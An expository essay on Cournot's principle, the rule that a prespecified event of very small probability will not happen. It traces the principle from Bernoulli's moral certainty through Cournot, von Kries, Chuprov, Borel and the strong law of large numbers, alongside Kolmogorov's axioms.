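# Cournot's principle: how probability theorists connected the axioms to observed events

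## What the probability axioms say, and what they leave out

Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. It is named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist. It is a bridge principle, a statement outside the mathematics that links a probability to something observable. Nobody can prove it from the axioms of probability theory. People who accept it want to turn a calculated probability into an expectation about an actual coin, gas or population. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, counts Jacob Bernoulli, Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov among the scores of authorities who thought it fundamental. Shafer adds that many mathematicians and philosophers now reject it because every lottery has a winning ticket, even though each ticket was unlikely to win.

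A coin toss shows the difficulty that the principle addresses. Suppose a model gives a coin probability 0.5 of landing heads. Under the model, one toss may land heads or tails, and ten tosses may give five heads, seven or none, since all these results have positive probability. We can refute the claim that a table is two metres long, give or take a millimetre, by measuring it. We can't refute the number 0.5 that way with any finite record of tosses, because every record is possible if the number is correct.

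### The axioms

The mathematics begins with a sample space, the set of all outcomes that the model allows, usually written Ω. For two tosses of a coin Ω has four members: HH, HT, TH and TT. An event is a set of outcomes, so the event "both tosses agree" is the set {HH, TT}. A probability measure P is a function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each event and obeys the axioms. The standard axioms are those of Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of a short German monograph from 1933. In slightly modernised notation they are:

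- **Axioms I and II.** The events form a field that contains Ω. If A and B are events, then so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
- **Axiom III.** Every event A has a probability P(A) ≥ 0.
- **Axiom IV.** P(Ω) = 1.
- **Axiom V.** If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
- **Axiom VI.** If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … is a shrinking sequence of events and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

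Only Axiom VI goes beyond finite cases. Given the other five, it is equivalent to countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over an infinite list of mutually exclusive events: P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …. It rules out some assignments of probability that satisfy Axioms I to V. In one example, the outcomes are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and the events are the finite sets and the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. Every finite set has probability 0, and every other event has probability 1. This breaks Axiom VI because the sets {n, n+1, n+2, …} shrink to the empty set as n grows, but each has probability 1.

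Kolmogorov adopted the sixth axiom because researchers had found it useful, not because experience supported it. He wrote that it was "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning", since any process people can observe yields only finitely many distinguishable events.

The axioms place almost no restrictions on the probabilities of individual outcomes. Kolmogorov points out that on a finite sample space, any non-negative numbers that sum to 1 can serve as these probabilities. A coin's probability of landing heads could be 0.5, 0.9, or 1, and each would satisfy the axioms. A mathematician can use the axioms to calculate some probabilities from others (for example, the probability that A does not occur is 1 − P(A)), but the first probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

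Most of what follows uses two further definitions, independence and the product measure. Events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The product measure Pⁿ extends this to n repetitions of an experiment by assigning each sequence of outcomes the product of its single-trial probabilities. If heads has probability p, two tosses give HH with probability p², HT and TH with probability p(1 − p) each, and TT with probability (1 − p)².

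The axioms do not require repeated tosses to follow the product measure. For two tosses, a measure can give HH and TT probability ½ each and the other two outcomes probability 0. This satisfies all the axioms, and each toss taken alone has probability ½ of heads, yet the second toss matches the first with probability 1. Kolmogorov credited independence with making probability a science of its own, with its own methods. He also thought that stating when we may regard real events as independent was among the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences, but he left that problem out of his book.

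### Areas and masses obey the same axioms

The probability axioms can hold for quantities that involve no chance. For example, P(A) could be the share of a square plot's area that lies in region A. Shares are never negative, the whole plot has share 1, and the combined share of two regions that do not overlap is the sum of their shares. The western half and the southern half are even independent, since they overlap in a quarter of the plot and ¼ = ½ × ½. If a kilogram of sand is scattered unevenly over the plot and P(A) is the share of the sand in region A, the axioms still hold, with different numbers.

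In 1932, the Italian mathematician Francesco Cantelli developed a theory that kept much of the mathematics of probability without its vocabulary. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) describes how he started from sets of points with an area, avoided the words "event", "probability" and "independence", and called two sets "multipliable" where a probabilist would call them independent. Kolmogorov also stated explicitly that his axioms admit "an unlimited number of concrete interpretations", including some that have nothing to do with random events.

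Our ordinary expectations about a probability of 0.5 come from our habits with the word "probability", not from the axioms. To show this, Bruno Galvan (2018), in *Generalization of the Born rule*, suggests calling the measure "sorability" and developing the theory of sorability spaces, conditional sorability and so on. Every theorem still holds, but someone told that heads has sorability 0.5 has no idea what to expect of the coin.

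### Equally likely cases

For about two hundred years before Kolmogorov, mathematicians worked with a definition that did determine an event's probability. Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718 took it to be the number of equally likely cases in which the event happens, divided by the total number of such cases. A die can land in six equally likely ways, and three of them give an even number, so an even number has probability 3/6.

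Shafer and Vovk (2003) show in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that, on this definition, the rules of probability are theorems about counting. If A and B cannot both happen, the number of cases that favour "A or B" is the number that favour A plus the number that favour B, and dividing by the total number of cases gives the addition rule. The multiplication rule holds because the fraction of cases that favour both A and B equals the fraction that favour A times the fraction of those that also favour B. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians extended the definition to continuous quantities by comparing lengths, areas or volumes instead of counting cases.

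The product measure also follows from defining probability by equally likely outcomes. If an experiment has k equally likely outcomes, then n repetitions have kⁿ possible sequences. If these are also treated as equally likely, each has probability 1/kⁿ, the product of the n individual probabilities of 1/k. Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, stresses how much was lost in the modern theory: because a probability measure is now any function that obeys the axioms, the product rule no longer follows from the definition and must be stated as a separate assumption.

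Critics called the old definition circular, since "equally likely" looks like another way of saying "equally probable". It also has trouble with a bent coin, which has two cases but no reason to count them equally. A more basic problem is that the definition does not connect probability to observation. Even if a coin has two perfectly equivalent sides, the ratio ½ is a fact about a list of cases, and it does not follow that half of any actual tosses will be heads. In *The Theory of Probability*, a reprint of a 1956 essay, Kolmogorov (2004) shows how readily people make that step. As far as he knew, nobody had ever tossed twelve-sided dice in large numbers, yet he had "no doubt" that 12,000 tosses would show each face about a thousand times. Probably no reader doubts it either, but that confidence has to rest on something besides the count of faces.

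### Bernoulli's theorem

The obvious candidate is the theorem that Bernoulli published in 1713, now also called the weak law of large numbers. Let an event have probability p on each of n independent trials, and let m be the number of trials on which it occurs, so that m/n is its relative frequency. Then for every ε > 0

P(|m/n − p| > ε) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²),

where the P on the left is the product measure for the n trials. For fixed ε the bound goes to 0 as n grows, so in many independent trials the relative frequency is very probably close to the probability.

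The short proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. Each trial scores 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Variances add for independent trials, so the total m has variance np(1 − p). Dividing m by n divides the variance by n², so the relative frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity differs from its mean by more than ε is at most its variance divided by ε². (If the probability were greater, those outcomes alone would push the average squared distance above the variance.) This gives the first bound. The second follows because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼.

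For 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1/(4 × 10,000 × 0.0025) = 0.01. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the number of heads lies between 4,500 and 5,500 with probability at least 0.99.

This bound is very loose, and the true probability of landing outside that range is below 10⁻²⁰. Kolmogorov's essay gives a sharper bound for the same n. Whatever the value of p, the frequency falls within 0.02 of p with probability above 0.9999, where Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 0.9375. Galvan complains that textbooks often cite the limit as n goes to infinity as if it explained why frequencies match probabilities, although a limit doesn't show how many trials are enough. Even a crude bound like Chebyshev's does show this. It guarantees that 25,000 trials are enough for a frequency of 0.5 ± 0.1 with probability at least 0.999.

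### The regress

So a statement about a single toss (heads has probability 0.5) has become a statement about a long series (the frequency lies near 0.5 with probability at least 0.99), but the new statement is still about a probability. Ten thousand tails in a row remain possible, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the probability of all tails is above zero for every number of tosses n. Kolmogorov acknowledged in 1956 that any useful estimate of how close the frequency comes to the probability brings in a new probability, and he thought the resulting indefiniteness "quite unavoidable".

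Bernoulli's theorem can be restated as geometry. If the numbers between 0 and 1 are written in binary, with 1 standing for heads and 0 for tails, then the probability of any event in a series of fair, independent tosses equals the length of the corresponding set of numbers. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus used this correspondence in the 1920s. In these terms, the theorem implies that the numbers with fewer than 4,500 or more than 5,500 ones among their first 10,000 binary digits take up at most a hundredth of the interval. This is a fact about lengths and does not by itself predict how a coin will land.

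The 0.99 can naturally be read as a frequency too. On this reading, if many people each toss the coin 10,000 times, about 99 in 100 of them, or more, will find a frequency between 0.45 and 0.55. Testing this requires many such series. If 10,000 people take part, they make a hundred million tosses in all. We call a person's series bad if its frequency falls outside the range, which has probability at most 0.01. By Bernoulli's theorem again, the share of bad series differs from the probability of a bad series by more than 0.05 with probability at most 0.01 × 0.99/(10,000 × 0.0025), or about 0.0004.

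This smaller probability, 0.0004, still has to be interpreted, and reading it as a frequency requires a series of series of series. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, notes that a frequency reading of the theorem seems to require repeating experiments that already consist of repetitions.

Shafer (2016), in *What does "frequentist" mean?*, explains the problem using the two probabilities in Bernoulli's theorem, the p inside the brackets and the P outside. Anyone who defines probability as relative frequency has to explain why p needs a theorem to connect it with frequency, and what P is a frequency of. The Victorian logician John Venn, who defined probability as a long-run proportion, avoided both questions by rejecting the theorem. His position is consistent, but it gives up the one result that specifies a number of trials and a margin of error.

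### Stopping the regress

Cournot's principle leaves the theorem unchanged but gives its two probabilities different interpretations. The inner one, p, can be any number from 0 to 1. The outer one is very close to 1, and under the principle an event with such a probability is practically certain, meaning that we can treat it as sure even though its probability is below 1. Somebody who accepts the fair-coin model and is about to toss the coin 10,000 times may therefore predict, without adding "probably", that the frequency of heads will be between 0.45 and 0.55. The answer to the question about the coin is that, if the model is right, a frequency in that range is practically certain, though not logically necessary.

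In its strong form, the principle is that an improbable event will not happen on one particular trial, and in its weak form, that the event will happen only rarely over many trials. A trial can itself be a series of 10,000 tosses, treated as one run of a larger experiment. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov held the strong form, according to Shafer and Vovk, while others, such as the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov, stated the weak one.

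The difference matters when we have only one series of tosses. The weak form implies that the frequency is usually close to the probability, but we still have to assume that this series is not an exception, which is the strong form again. The weak form also seems to leave part of the regress unresolved, since "rarely" is itself a claim about frequencies among series. Galvan warns against a related shortcut, defining practical certainty as one exception in a given number of trials, because that would build into the principle the link between probability and frequency that we hoped to derive from it.

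In both forms the event must be prespecified, meaning that somebody describes it before knowing the outcome, or at least without using the outcome. Otherwise the principle would always fail, because whatever sequence of heads and tails comes up in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin had a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Even with a prespecified event, the prediction about the coin requires the product measure as well as the principle and the axioms. If every toss copied the first, the frequency of heads would be 0 or 1 however long the series, even though each toss had probability ½ of landing heads. Galvan therefore lists the product rule for independent experiments as a separate postulate alongside Cournot's principle. Shafer and Vovk also worry that, even where independence looks reasonable, a model may describe one toss well enough for any practical purpose and still be slightly off, say with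 a probability of 0.5 where the true value is 0.501. Over a long enough series such errors add up, and the events to which the model gives a probability near 1 may no longer deserve practical certainty.

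## Bernoulli and Cournot: treating the very improbable as impossible

Bernoulli, whose theorem starts the regress, was also the first mathematician to offer a way out of it. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), translated into English as *The Art of Conjecturing*, he told readers to treat a high enough probability as if it were certainty. According to Mattmüller's *The difficult birth of stochastics* (2014), he did most of the work between 1684 and 1690. The book appeared eight years after his death, with its fourth and most philosophical part unfinished.

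### Moral certainty

When Bernoulli began, "probability" meant an argument for or against a claim, of the kind a judge weighs. The word was not part of the mathematics of games, and Christiaan Huygens's theory of dice and cards dealt with fair prices for gambles. Shafer's *The Significance of Jacob Bernoulli's Ars Conjectandi for the Philosophy of Probability* describes how Bernoulli joined the two by defining probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from certainty as a part differs from the whole. If certainty has five parts and three of them favour an outcome, the outcome has 3/5 of certainty.

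Bernoulli adopted an older idea, moral certainty, for the top of this scale. The theologian Jean Gerson, who died in 1429, had described a "moral" certainty based on probable conjectures rather than proof. Descartes popularized the term in 1644, as Oscar Sheynin recounts in the foreword to *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), another translation of the fourth part. Bernoulli gave it a number. He called something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if it has only as much certainty as moral certainty lacks. So if 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, anything with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible.

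Bernoulli gave 999/1000 only as an illustration. The ninth of his axioms for making conjectures was that, because complete certainty is so rare, "necessity and use" oblige us to take the morally certain as absolutely certain. He wanted magistrates to fix the level, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have a set standard and could not favour one side. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) also notes that Bernoulli did not mean his numbers to hold in all circumstances. Sheynin finds the demand for a legal standard too rigid and prefers Huygens's view that common sense should set the level, but in either case someone has to choose the level, because no theorem determines it.

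### The urn

Bernoulli's example is an urn with 3,000 white and 2,000 black tokens. A person who does not know these numbers draws one token at a time, puts it back, and keeps count of the colours. Bernoulli asks whether the person can draw often enough to make it morally certain that the count shows the ratio of three to two.

Bernoulli first noted that this has to mean a range around the ratio, which can be as narrow as we like, because the probability of hitting the exact ratio goes down as the draws increase. He also worried that the probability of landing in the range might have a ceiling, so that no number of draws would carry it past, say, three quarters. He thought perhaps nobody had considered this problem before, and his theorem rules it out.

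Bernoulli took the range from 29/50 to 31/50 (0.58 to 0.62) and calculated how many draws would give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the share of white tokens drawn falls inside it. His method gives 24,728 draws as enough for one side of the range and 25,550 for the other, so 25,550 are enough for both. For odds of 10,000 to 1 he found 31,258 draws, and for 100,000 to 1, 36,966. Each tenfold increase in the odds requires only 5,708 more draws.

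These figures are much higher than necessary. The normal approximation, which Bernoulli did not have, gives about 6,500 draws for odds of 1,000 to 1. Sheynin reports that the statistician Karl Pearson called Bernoulli's estimate "crude" and thought it would ruin anyone who applied it. But Chebyshev's inequality would require about 600,000 draws in the same case, so Bernoulli's longer argument was good by that standard. He needed only a finite number for his purpose. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (2013) explains that his nephew Nicolaus later reversed the problem by fixing the number of trials and asking how much precision it gives.

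Bernoulli was mainly interested in diseases and the weather, where nobody can count the possible cases the way one counts tokens. There the unknown ratio has to be inferred from the observed share. Moral certainty seems to allow this, because if we may treat it as sure that the share will fall within 0.02 of the ratio, then we may treat it as sure that the ratio lies within 0.02 of the share. But Bernoulli calculated his figure of 25,550 draws for a ratio of three to two, and the observer doesn't know the ratio. A bound that holds for every ratio solves this problem, but the one given by Chebyshev's inequality requires 625,000 draws to bring the probability of a miss down to 1/1000.

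Leibniz, who corresponded with Bernoulli about the project, never agreed that observations could give moral certainty. Among other things, he objected that new diseases keep appearing. Bernoulli answered that we would then need new observations, just as we would if someone changed the tokens in the urn. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the conclusion depends on the ratio staying constant while we observe, which moral certainty can't guarantee.

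### D'Alembert and Buffon

In the 1760s the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert considered a long run of one result in a game with two equally likely results. According to Shafer and Vovk, he held that a run of a hundred may be metaphysically possible but is physically impossible, and that it has never happened and never will.

This is hard to fault as a prediction. The probability that a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If eight billion people had each completed a hundred tosses every second since the Big Bang, the probability that any of them had seen all heads would be about 0.003. But it is a much weaker explanation of why runs are special, because any other sequence of a hundred results, written down in full beforehand, has exactly the same probability. Shafer and Vovk think that d'Alembert muddled the discussion.

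In 1777 the naturalist Buffon treated moral and physical certainty as differing in degree. He called an event with probability 9999/10000 morally certain, and one with a far higher probability, such as tomorrow's sunrise, physically certain. He took the threshold for moral certainty from mortality tables, which gave a man of fifty-six about 1 chance in 10,000 of dying within the next day. A healthy man of that age does not fear dying before tomorrow, so Buffon concluded that we should count any probability this small as zero.

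This approach improves on Bernoulli's appeal to magistrates by starting from how people already behave. However, the man may ignore the risk because he can do little about it in a day, not because he regards his death as impossible. The risk also adds up, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. At 1 in 10,000 a day, the probability of dying within a year is about 1 in 28, which nobody would call zero. So even if he is morally certain each morning of surviving the day, he can't conclude with moral certainty that he will survive the year.

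### Cournot's cone

By the time Cournot wrote, the application of probability was in some disrepute. Martin (1995), in *Probabilités et philosophie des mathématiques chez Cournot*, quotes the philosopher Auguste Comte, who called the basic notion of numerical probability irrational, and the mathematician Louis Poinsot, who in 1836 described its use in moral questions as a kind of aberration of the mind. Cournot responded by separating the mathematics from its application. He defined probability as a ratio of numbers of chances, without reference to experience or to what anyone knows, and then asked how such a ratio relates to the world.

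In the fourth chapter of his 1843 treatise, in English *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (Cournot, 2013), Cournot takes up whether probability theory is a mere *jeu d'esprit* or describes laws that govern real things. He writes that the book has been "pure arithmetic" up to that point, and more mathematics can't settle the question.

For Bernoulli, everything that happens is certain in itself, and contingency mainly reflects our ignorance. Cournot held instead that a chance event results from the meeting of causal series that develop independently. If two brothers serve in the same corps and die in the same battle, their kinship may have helped cause this, since the younger may have followed the elder into the army. If they die on the same day in separate battles on distant frontiers, the coincidence is due to chance. An intelligence that knew all the causes would still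 find the two series independent, so chance in this sense doesn't disappear with better knowledge.

Cournot's best-known example of physical impossibility is a cone balanced on its tip. His others include a blow that strikes a sphere exactly towards its centre and so causes no spin, a perfectly accurate balance, and a disc that falls on a tiled floor with its centre exactly where the diagonals of a tile cross. He explains the reasoning using the case of someone trying to mark the centre of a circle. Skill and good instruments bring the mark into a small area around the centre. Within that area, neither the eye nor the instrument guides the hand any further, and whatever fixes the mark's final position has no connection with the circle's geometry. The mark could land on infinitely many points, and only one of them, already determined by the circle, is the centre. Hitting it is therefore like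 drawing, blindfolded, the one white ball from an urn that also holds infinitely many black ones. Likewise, nothing in the causes that act on the cone favours the single position in which it would balance.

Cournot concludes from such cases that a physically impossible event is one whose mathematical probability is infinitely small. He distinguishes this from mathematical or metaphysical impossibility. A cone standing on its tip involves no contradiction, so it is possible in those senses, but it never happens.

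Bernoulli's theorem extends this idea from cones and circles to ordinary probabilities, which makes it far more useful. Suppose an urn holds two white balls for every black one. As the number of draws grows without limit, the probability that the share of white balls differs from 2/3 by more than any given amount becomes infinitely small, so such a difference is physically impossible. The number 2/3, though far from both 0 and 1, therefore describes something in nature, the ratio observed in long series of draws. Cournot even redefined probability 1, the standard with which we compare other probabilities, as physical certainty rather than logical necessity. An event is physically certain if its opposite is physically impossible.

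Cournot knew, however, that no one can draw infinitely many balls. Shafer quotes a passage in which he grants that an "infinitely small" probability can only be an exceedingly small one, just as the tip of a very sharp needle is not a mathematical point. His numerical examples use finite numbers of draws. In 9,000 draws from the same urn, the number of white balls lies between 5,819 and 6,181 with probability 19,999/20,000, and in nine million draws it lies between 5,994,260 and 6,005,740 with the same probability. He singled out 1 in 20,000 largely because it is easy to remember, since the corresponding deviation is about six times the one that has an even chance of being exceeded. So Cournot, like Bernoulli, still had to choose a level of probability when dealing with a real series, even though physical impossibility sounds like a fact about the world.

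### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Cournot added a comment on his definition that later readers have found more important than the definition itself. In Shafer and Vovk's translation, he wrote that "only this remark" gives the theory of probability substance, an "objective and phenomenal value". The phrase comes from Kant, who distinguished phenomena, the objects of experience, from things in themselves. Cournot meant that the remark connects the theory with what we can observe.

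Shafer and Vovk distinguish the claim that events of very small probability do not happen from the claim that probability theory gains empirical meaning only by ruling such events out. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, thinks Cournot may have been the first to make the second claim.

Bernoulli held only the first claim. He treated a probability of 3/5 as a share of certainty that a person could act on directly. One of his axioms concerns someone trapped by fire who can escape only by jumping, either from the roof or from a lower floor. Jumping from the lower floor is the better choice, even though neither jump is safe and neither outcome is morally certain. Anyone who accepts the second claim has to say that "this jump has probability 3/5 of ending well" has empirical content only when it helps to give another event, such as a particular frequency of good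 outcomes over many jumps, a probability close to 0 or 1.

It is less clear how much of the second claim Cournot intended. Sheynin's translation has "that sole remark" in place of "only this remark", which allows a weaker reading, that the remark is enough by itself to give the theory objective value but there might be other ways to do so. Cournot also allowed for probabilities that depend on ignorance. Suppose one gambler bets on a double six and another on a two and a one, and neither knows whether the dice are regular. The first bet wins in one combination out of 36 and the second in two, so fair stakes are in the ratio 1 to 2, even if the dice are so irregular that the double six is the likelier result. An umpire who knew about the dice could not honestly approve those stakes. The gamblers can use the calculus to set their stakes without treating any event as physically impossible. So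 if Cournot made the exclusive claim, he made it only about objective probability.

### "Unlikely" is not "impossible"

The most influential critic was the German philosopher Johannes von Kries, in an 1886 book. He accepted Bernoulli's theorem as mathematics, but argued that it shows only that a large deviation of the frequency from the probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. In his view, the theorem does not establish whether the deviation will happen, and to conclude that it will not is to repeat d'Alembert's mistake.

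Bernoulli calculated that with 25,550 draws, the probability of a share outside the range is less than 1/1001. A misleading share is therefore about as unlikely as ten heads in a row with a fair coin (probability 1/1024), or less likely. People who toss coins for an afternoon do sometimes see ten heads in a row. More draws would make a misleading share as unlikely as twenty or fifty heads in a row, but still possible.

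Von Kries also thought that the mathematicians had cheated in a larger way. They began with probabilities that expressed somebody's expectations, added the rule that small probabilities can be neglected, and then claimed to have found objective probabilities in nature. He proposed replacing this rule with a principle about the *Spielräume*, the ranges of circumstances that can produce each case. Under this principle, probabilities are objective when equally many arrangements of the circumstances lead to each case, when this stays true as we trace the circumstances back in time, and when nothing else bears on what we should expect. Shafer and Vovk report that the principle did not last because no one knew how to use it, but that his criticism of moral certainty was widely accepted in Germany.

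Emanuel Czuber repeated the criticism more bluntly in a leading textbook of 1903. He named Bernoulli, d'Alembert, Buffon and the English logician Augustus De Morgan as believers in moral certainty and said they were all wrong, because an event can happen however small its probability. This objection doesn't refute Cournot, who had himself said that a physically impossible event remains metaphysically possible. In Britain, John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that "a very unlikely thing will not happen at all". Venn had a better reason than Czuber, because he defined probability as a long-run proportion, and saying that an improbable event never happens contradicts that definition.

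Cournot's position yields a prediction and von Kries's does not, although Shafer and Vovk say that the dispute can look like a quibble about words. Cournot says that the deviation will not happen, von Kries says that it is as unlikely as other things we don't expect, and both then proceed as if it will not happen. Suppose we model a coin as fair and 10,000 tosses give 9,000 heads. On Cournot's view, the model ruled out this result, so we should give up the model. Someone who says only that the result is as improbable as other improbable things has no conflict between the model and this result, or any other. The model then predicts nothing, and experience could never count against it.

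This reply seems right, but it shows only that we need some rule for excluding events, not that Cournot's rule is true. Von Kries could accept the need and still say that we are deciding to take a risk, which is close to what Bernoulli meant by "necessity and use". The reply also doesn't support the second claim, since von Kries believed that the *Spielräume* supplied another connection with the world. The rule had support outside philosophy in any case. Ludwig Boltzmann used vanishingly small probabilities to explain why heat does not flow backwards, and in 1901 Georg Bohlmann and Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz wrote in the German encyclopedia of mathematics that anyone who applies probability must first decide what level counts as practical certainty.

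### From Cournot's lemma to Cournot's principle

The main champion of Cournot's argument was Aleksandr Chuprov, who became professor of statistics in Petersburg in 1910. Von Kries had barely noticed Cournot, but Chuprov called him the real founder of the modern philosophy of statistics. (Sheynin, who translated both Cournot and Bernoulli, finds some of Chuprov's praise exaggerated.) Chuprov named the rule about small probabilities "Cournot's lemma" and treated its weak form as a basic principle of the logic of the probable.

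Andrei Markov, the Petersburg mathematician after whom Markov chains are named, learned about mathematical statistics from Chuprov, and his textbook contains a similar rule. Markov wrote that the closer an event's probability is to one, the more reason we have to expect it, and that in practical questions we are "forced" to regard events as certain when their probability is more or less close to one. He therefore counted finding events whose probabilities are close to one or zero among the most important tasks of probability theory. He did not specify how close the probability must be, and like Bernoulli he appealed to practical need. He was probably following Bernoulli deliberately, since he also tightened the inequalities in Bernoulli's proof and in 1913 arranged a Russian translation of the fourth part of Bernoulli's book for its bicentenary.

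Chuprov's student Oskar Anderson brought the idea into German, calling it both the *Cournotsche Lemma* (Cournot's lemma) and the *Cournotsche Brücke* (Cournot's bridge). The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet took it up from Anderson but disliked the word "lemma", because a lemma is a statement proved on the way to a theorem, and this one cannot be proved. In 1949 he proposed *principe de Cournot* instead, and writers in French, German and English adopted it during the 1950s. It never became the only name, and Shafer also lists "the principle of improbability" and "the principle of practical certainty".

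## Borel and Lévy: one law to connect probability with experience

By the time Fréchet proposed the name "Cournot's principle" in 1949, Émile Borel had been defending the principle in print for more than forty years. In 1909 Borel also published a theorem that may seem to make the principle unnecessary. Bernoulli's theorem always leaves some probability, however small, that the frequency of heads will be misleading, but Borel's theorem concerns an endless series of tosses, for which that probability is exactly zero.

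### The strong law of large numbers

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and let m be the number of heads in the first n tosses. Borel's theorem, the strong law of large numbers, is that m/n converges to ½ with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem is only that m/n is very probably close to ½ for any single large n. This doesn't exclude the possibility that m/n never settles and keeps straying from ½ at longer and longer intervals, but the strong law gives that possibility probability 0.

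Borel wrote about trials and digits rather than coins. We can restate the strong law, like Bernoulli's theorem, in terms of binary digits and lengths. The numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are half ones in the limit have total length 1. The number 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, is one of them, but 1/7, which is 0.001001…, is not. Georg Faber, who proved the theorem in a different way in 1910, noted that every interval, however short, contains as many exceptions as there are real numbers, although all the exceptions together have length zero (quoted in Barone and Novikoff 1978, *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*).

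Giving a length to such a scattered set requires countable additivity. Its role is easiest to see in the proof that Felix Hausdorff published in 1914, which Barone and Novikoff consider the first fully accurate reworking of Borel's. Let Eₙ be the event that the frequency in the first n tosses misses ½ by at least ε. Chebyshev's inequality uses the average square of the miss. Hausdorff used the average fourth power, and obtained

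P(Eₙ) ≤ 3/(16ε⁴n²).

Hausdorff's bounds have a finite sum over all n because of the n² in the denominator, whereas Chebyshev's, 1/(4ε²n), add up to infinity. The probability that at least one of the events E_N, E_N+1, E_N+2, … occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is at most 3/(16ε⁴(N − 1)). This goes to 0 as N grows, so the probability that the frequency misses ½ by ε infinitely often is 0. The same holds for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the union of countably many events of probability 0 has probability 0, so the theorem follows.

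The last two steps use countable additivity, and finite additivity isn't enough. Any finite series of tosses can continue into infinite sequences whose frequency converges to ½ and into others whose frequency doesn't. With only finite additivity, the probabilities of all finite series are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for convergence to ½. Only countable additivity, the axiom whose empirical meaning Kolmogorov found almost impossible to explain, fixes that probability at 1.

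### The gaps in Borel's proof

Borel's argument was much weaker than Hausdorff's. The mathematician Mark Kac said of the 1909 paper that "all of its theorems are true but almost all of the proofs are false".

Borel began with an infinite sequence of independent trials in which the nth has probability pₙ of success. If the sum of the pₙ is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many trials succeed. If the sum is infinite, then with probability 1 infinitely many succeed. To apply this to coin tossing, he counted stage n as a "success" if the number of heads in the first 2n tosses was too far from n. He argued that the probabilities of these successes have a finite sum, and concluded that, with probability 1, the number of heads is too far from n at only finitely many stages.

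Barone and Novikoff find two main faults in this argument. The stages aren't independent, because the first 2n + 2 tosses include the first 2n, and a bad count at one stage makes a bad count at the next more likely. Borel also estimated the probabilities with a form of the central limit theorem (the theorem behind the normal approximation) more precise than anyone had yet proved. In addition, he tacitly assumed countable additivity when he passed to limits. The lack of independence turned out to be harmless, because when the sum is finite the conclusion holds for dependent trials too, as Hausdorff's proof shows for the coin and Francesco Cantelli argued more generally in 1917.

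Felix Bernstein raised the problem of independence in 1911, though about a different part of the paper, the one on continued fractions. Borel replied in 1912, in *Sur un problème de probabilités relatif aux fractions continues*, that the remark was correct in itself but did not affect his results. He later came across an old letter in which Henri Lebesgue had made the same objection when the paper first appeared, and admitted that he had forgotten it. Bru, Bru and Chung (2009), in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, argue that such carelessness was partly deliberate, because Borel thought that full rigour did little to convey an idea and that mathematical readers could supply the missing steps themselves.

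Borel also had philosophical reasons for avoiding countable additivity. According to Shafer and Vovk, he saw nothing absurd in infinitely many zero probabilities adding up to a positive one. He also wondered how anyone could choose a real number at random when most real numbers cannot be individually defined. He preferred to obtain probabilities as limits as the number of trials increases, because this keeps in view the finite situations that the infinite ones idealise.

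### Why the strong law does not reach the coin

Nobody can observe a limiting frequency, because every finite record is compatible with every limit. If we put 10,000 tails in front of a sequence whose frequency of heads converges to ½, the limit is still ½. A series with exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses could be the start of a sequence whose limit is 0.9, or of one that has no limit. Someone who knew only that the frequency converges to ½ could therefore predict nothing about any finite number of tosses.

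Hausdorff's inequality does allow a prediction. With ε = 0.05, it implies that, with probability at least 0.99, the frequency will stay between 0.45 and 0.55 at every toss after the first three million. This is stronger than Bernoulli's theorem because it covers all later tosses at once. But the prediction is still only probable, so we still have to explain how a probability of 0.99 relates to what we observe.

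Probability 1 also needs interpreting. An endless series of tails is one of the outcomes the model allows, and Hausdorff himself warned that probability 0 does not express impossibility. Which sets of sequences have probability 0 also depends on the measure. For a bent coin with probability 0.6 of heads, the frequency converges to 0.6 with probability 1, so the sequences with limit ½, which together had probability 1 for the fair coin, now have probability 0. In both cases, the limit is simply the probability we assumed. To conclude that an actual coin won't produce one of the exceptional sequences, we need a rule for excluding events of probability 0, and such a rule is a form of Cournot's principle.

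Some people accept the rule for probability 0 but not for small positive probabilities. Shafer and Vovk find this attitude among German-speaking mathematicians of the period, who treated sets of measure zero as impossible even while German critics rejected moral certainty. Borel and his French colleagues saw an infinitely small probability as only an idealisation of a very small one. The French view is more useful for coins because every finite record of fair coin tosses has a positive probability, so a rule restricted to probability 0 would exclude nothing anyone could observe.

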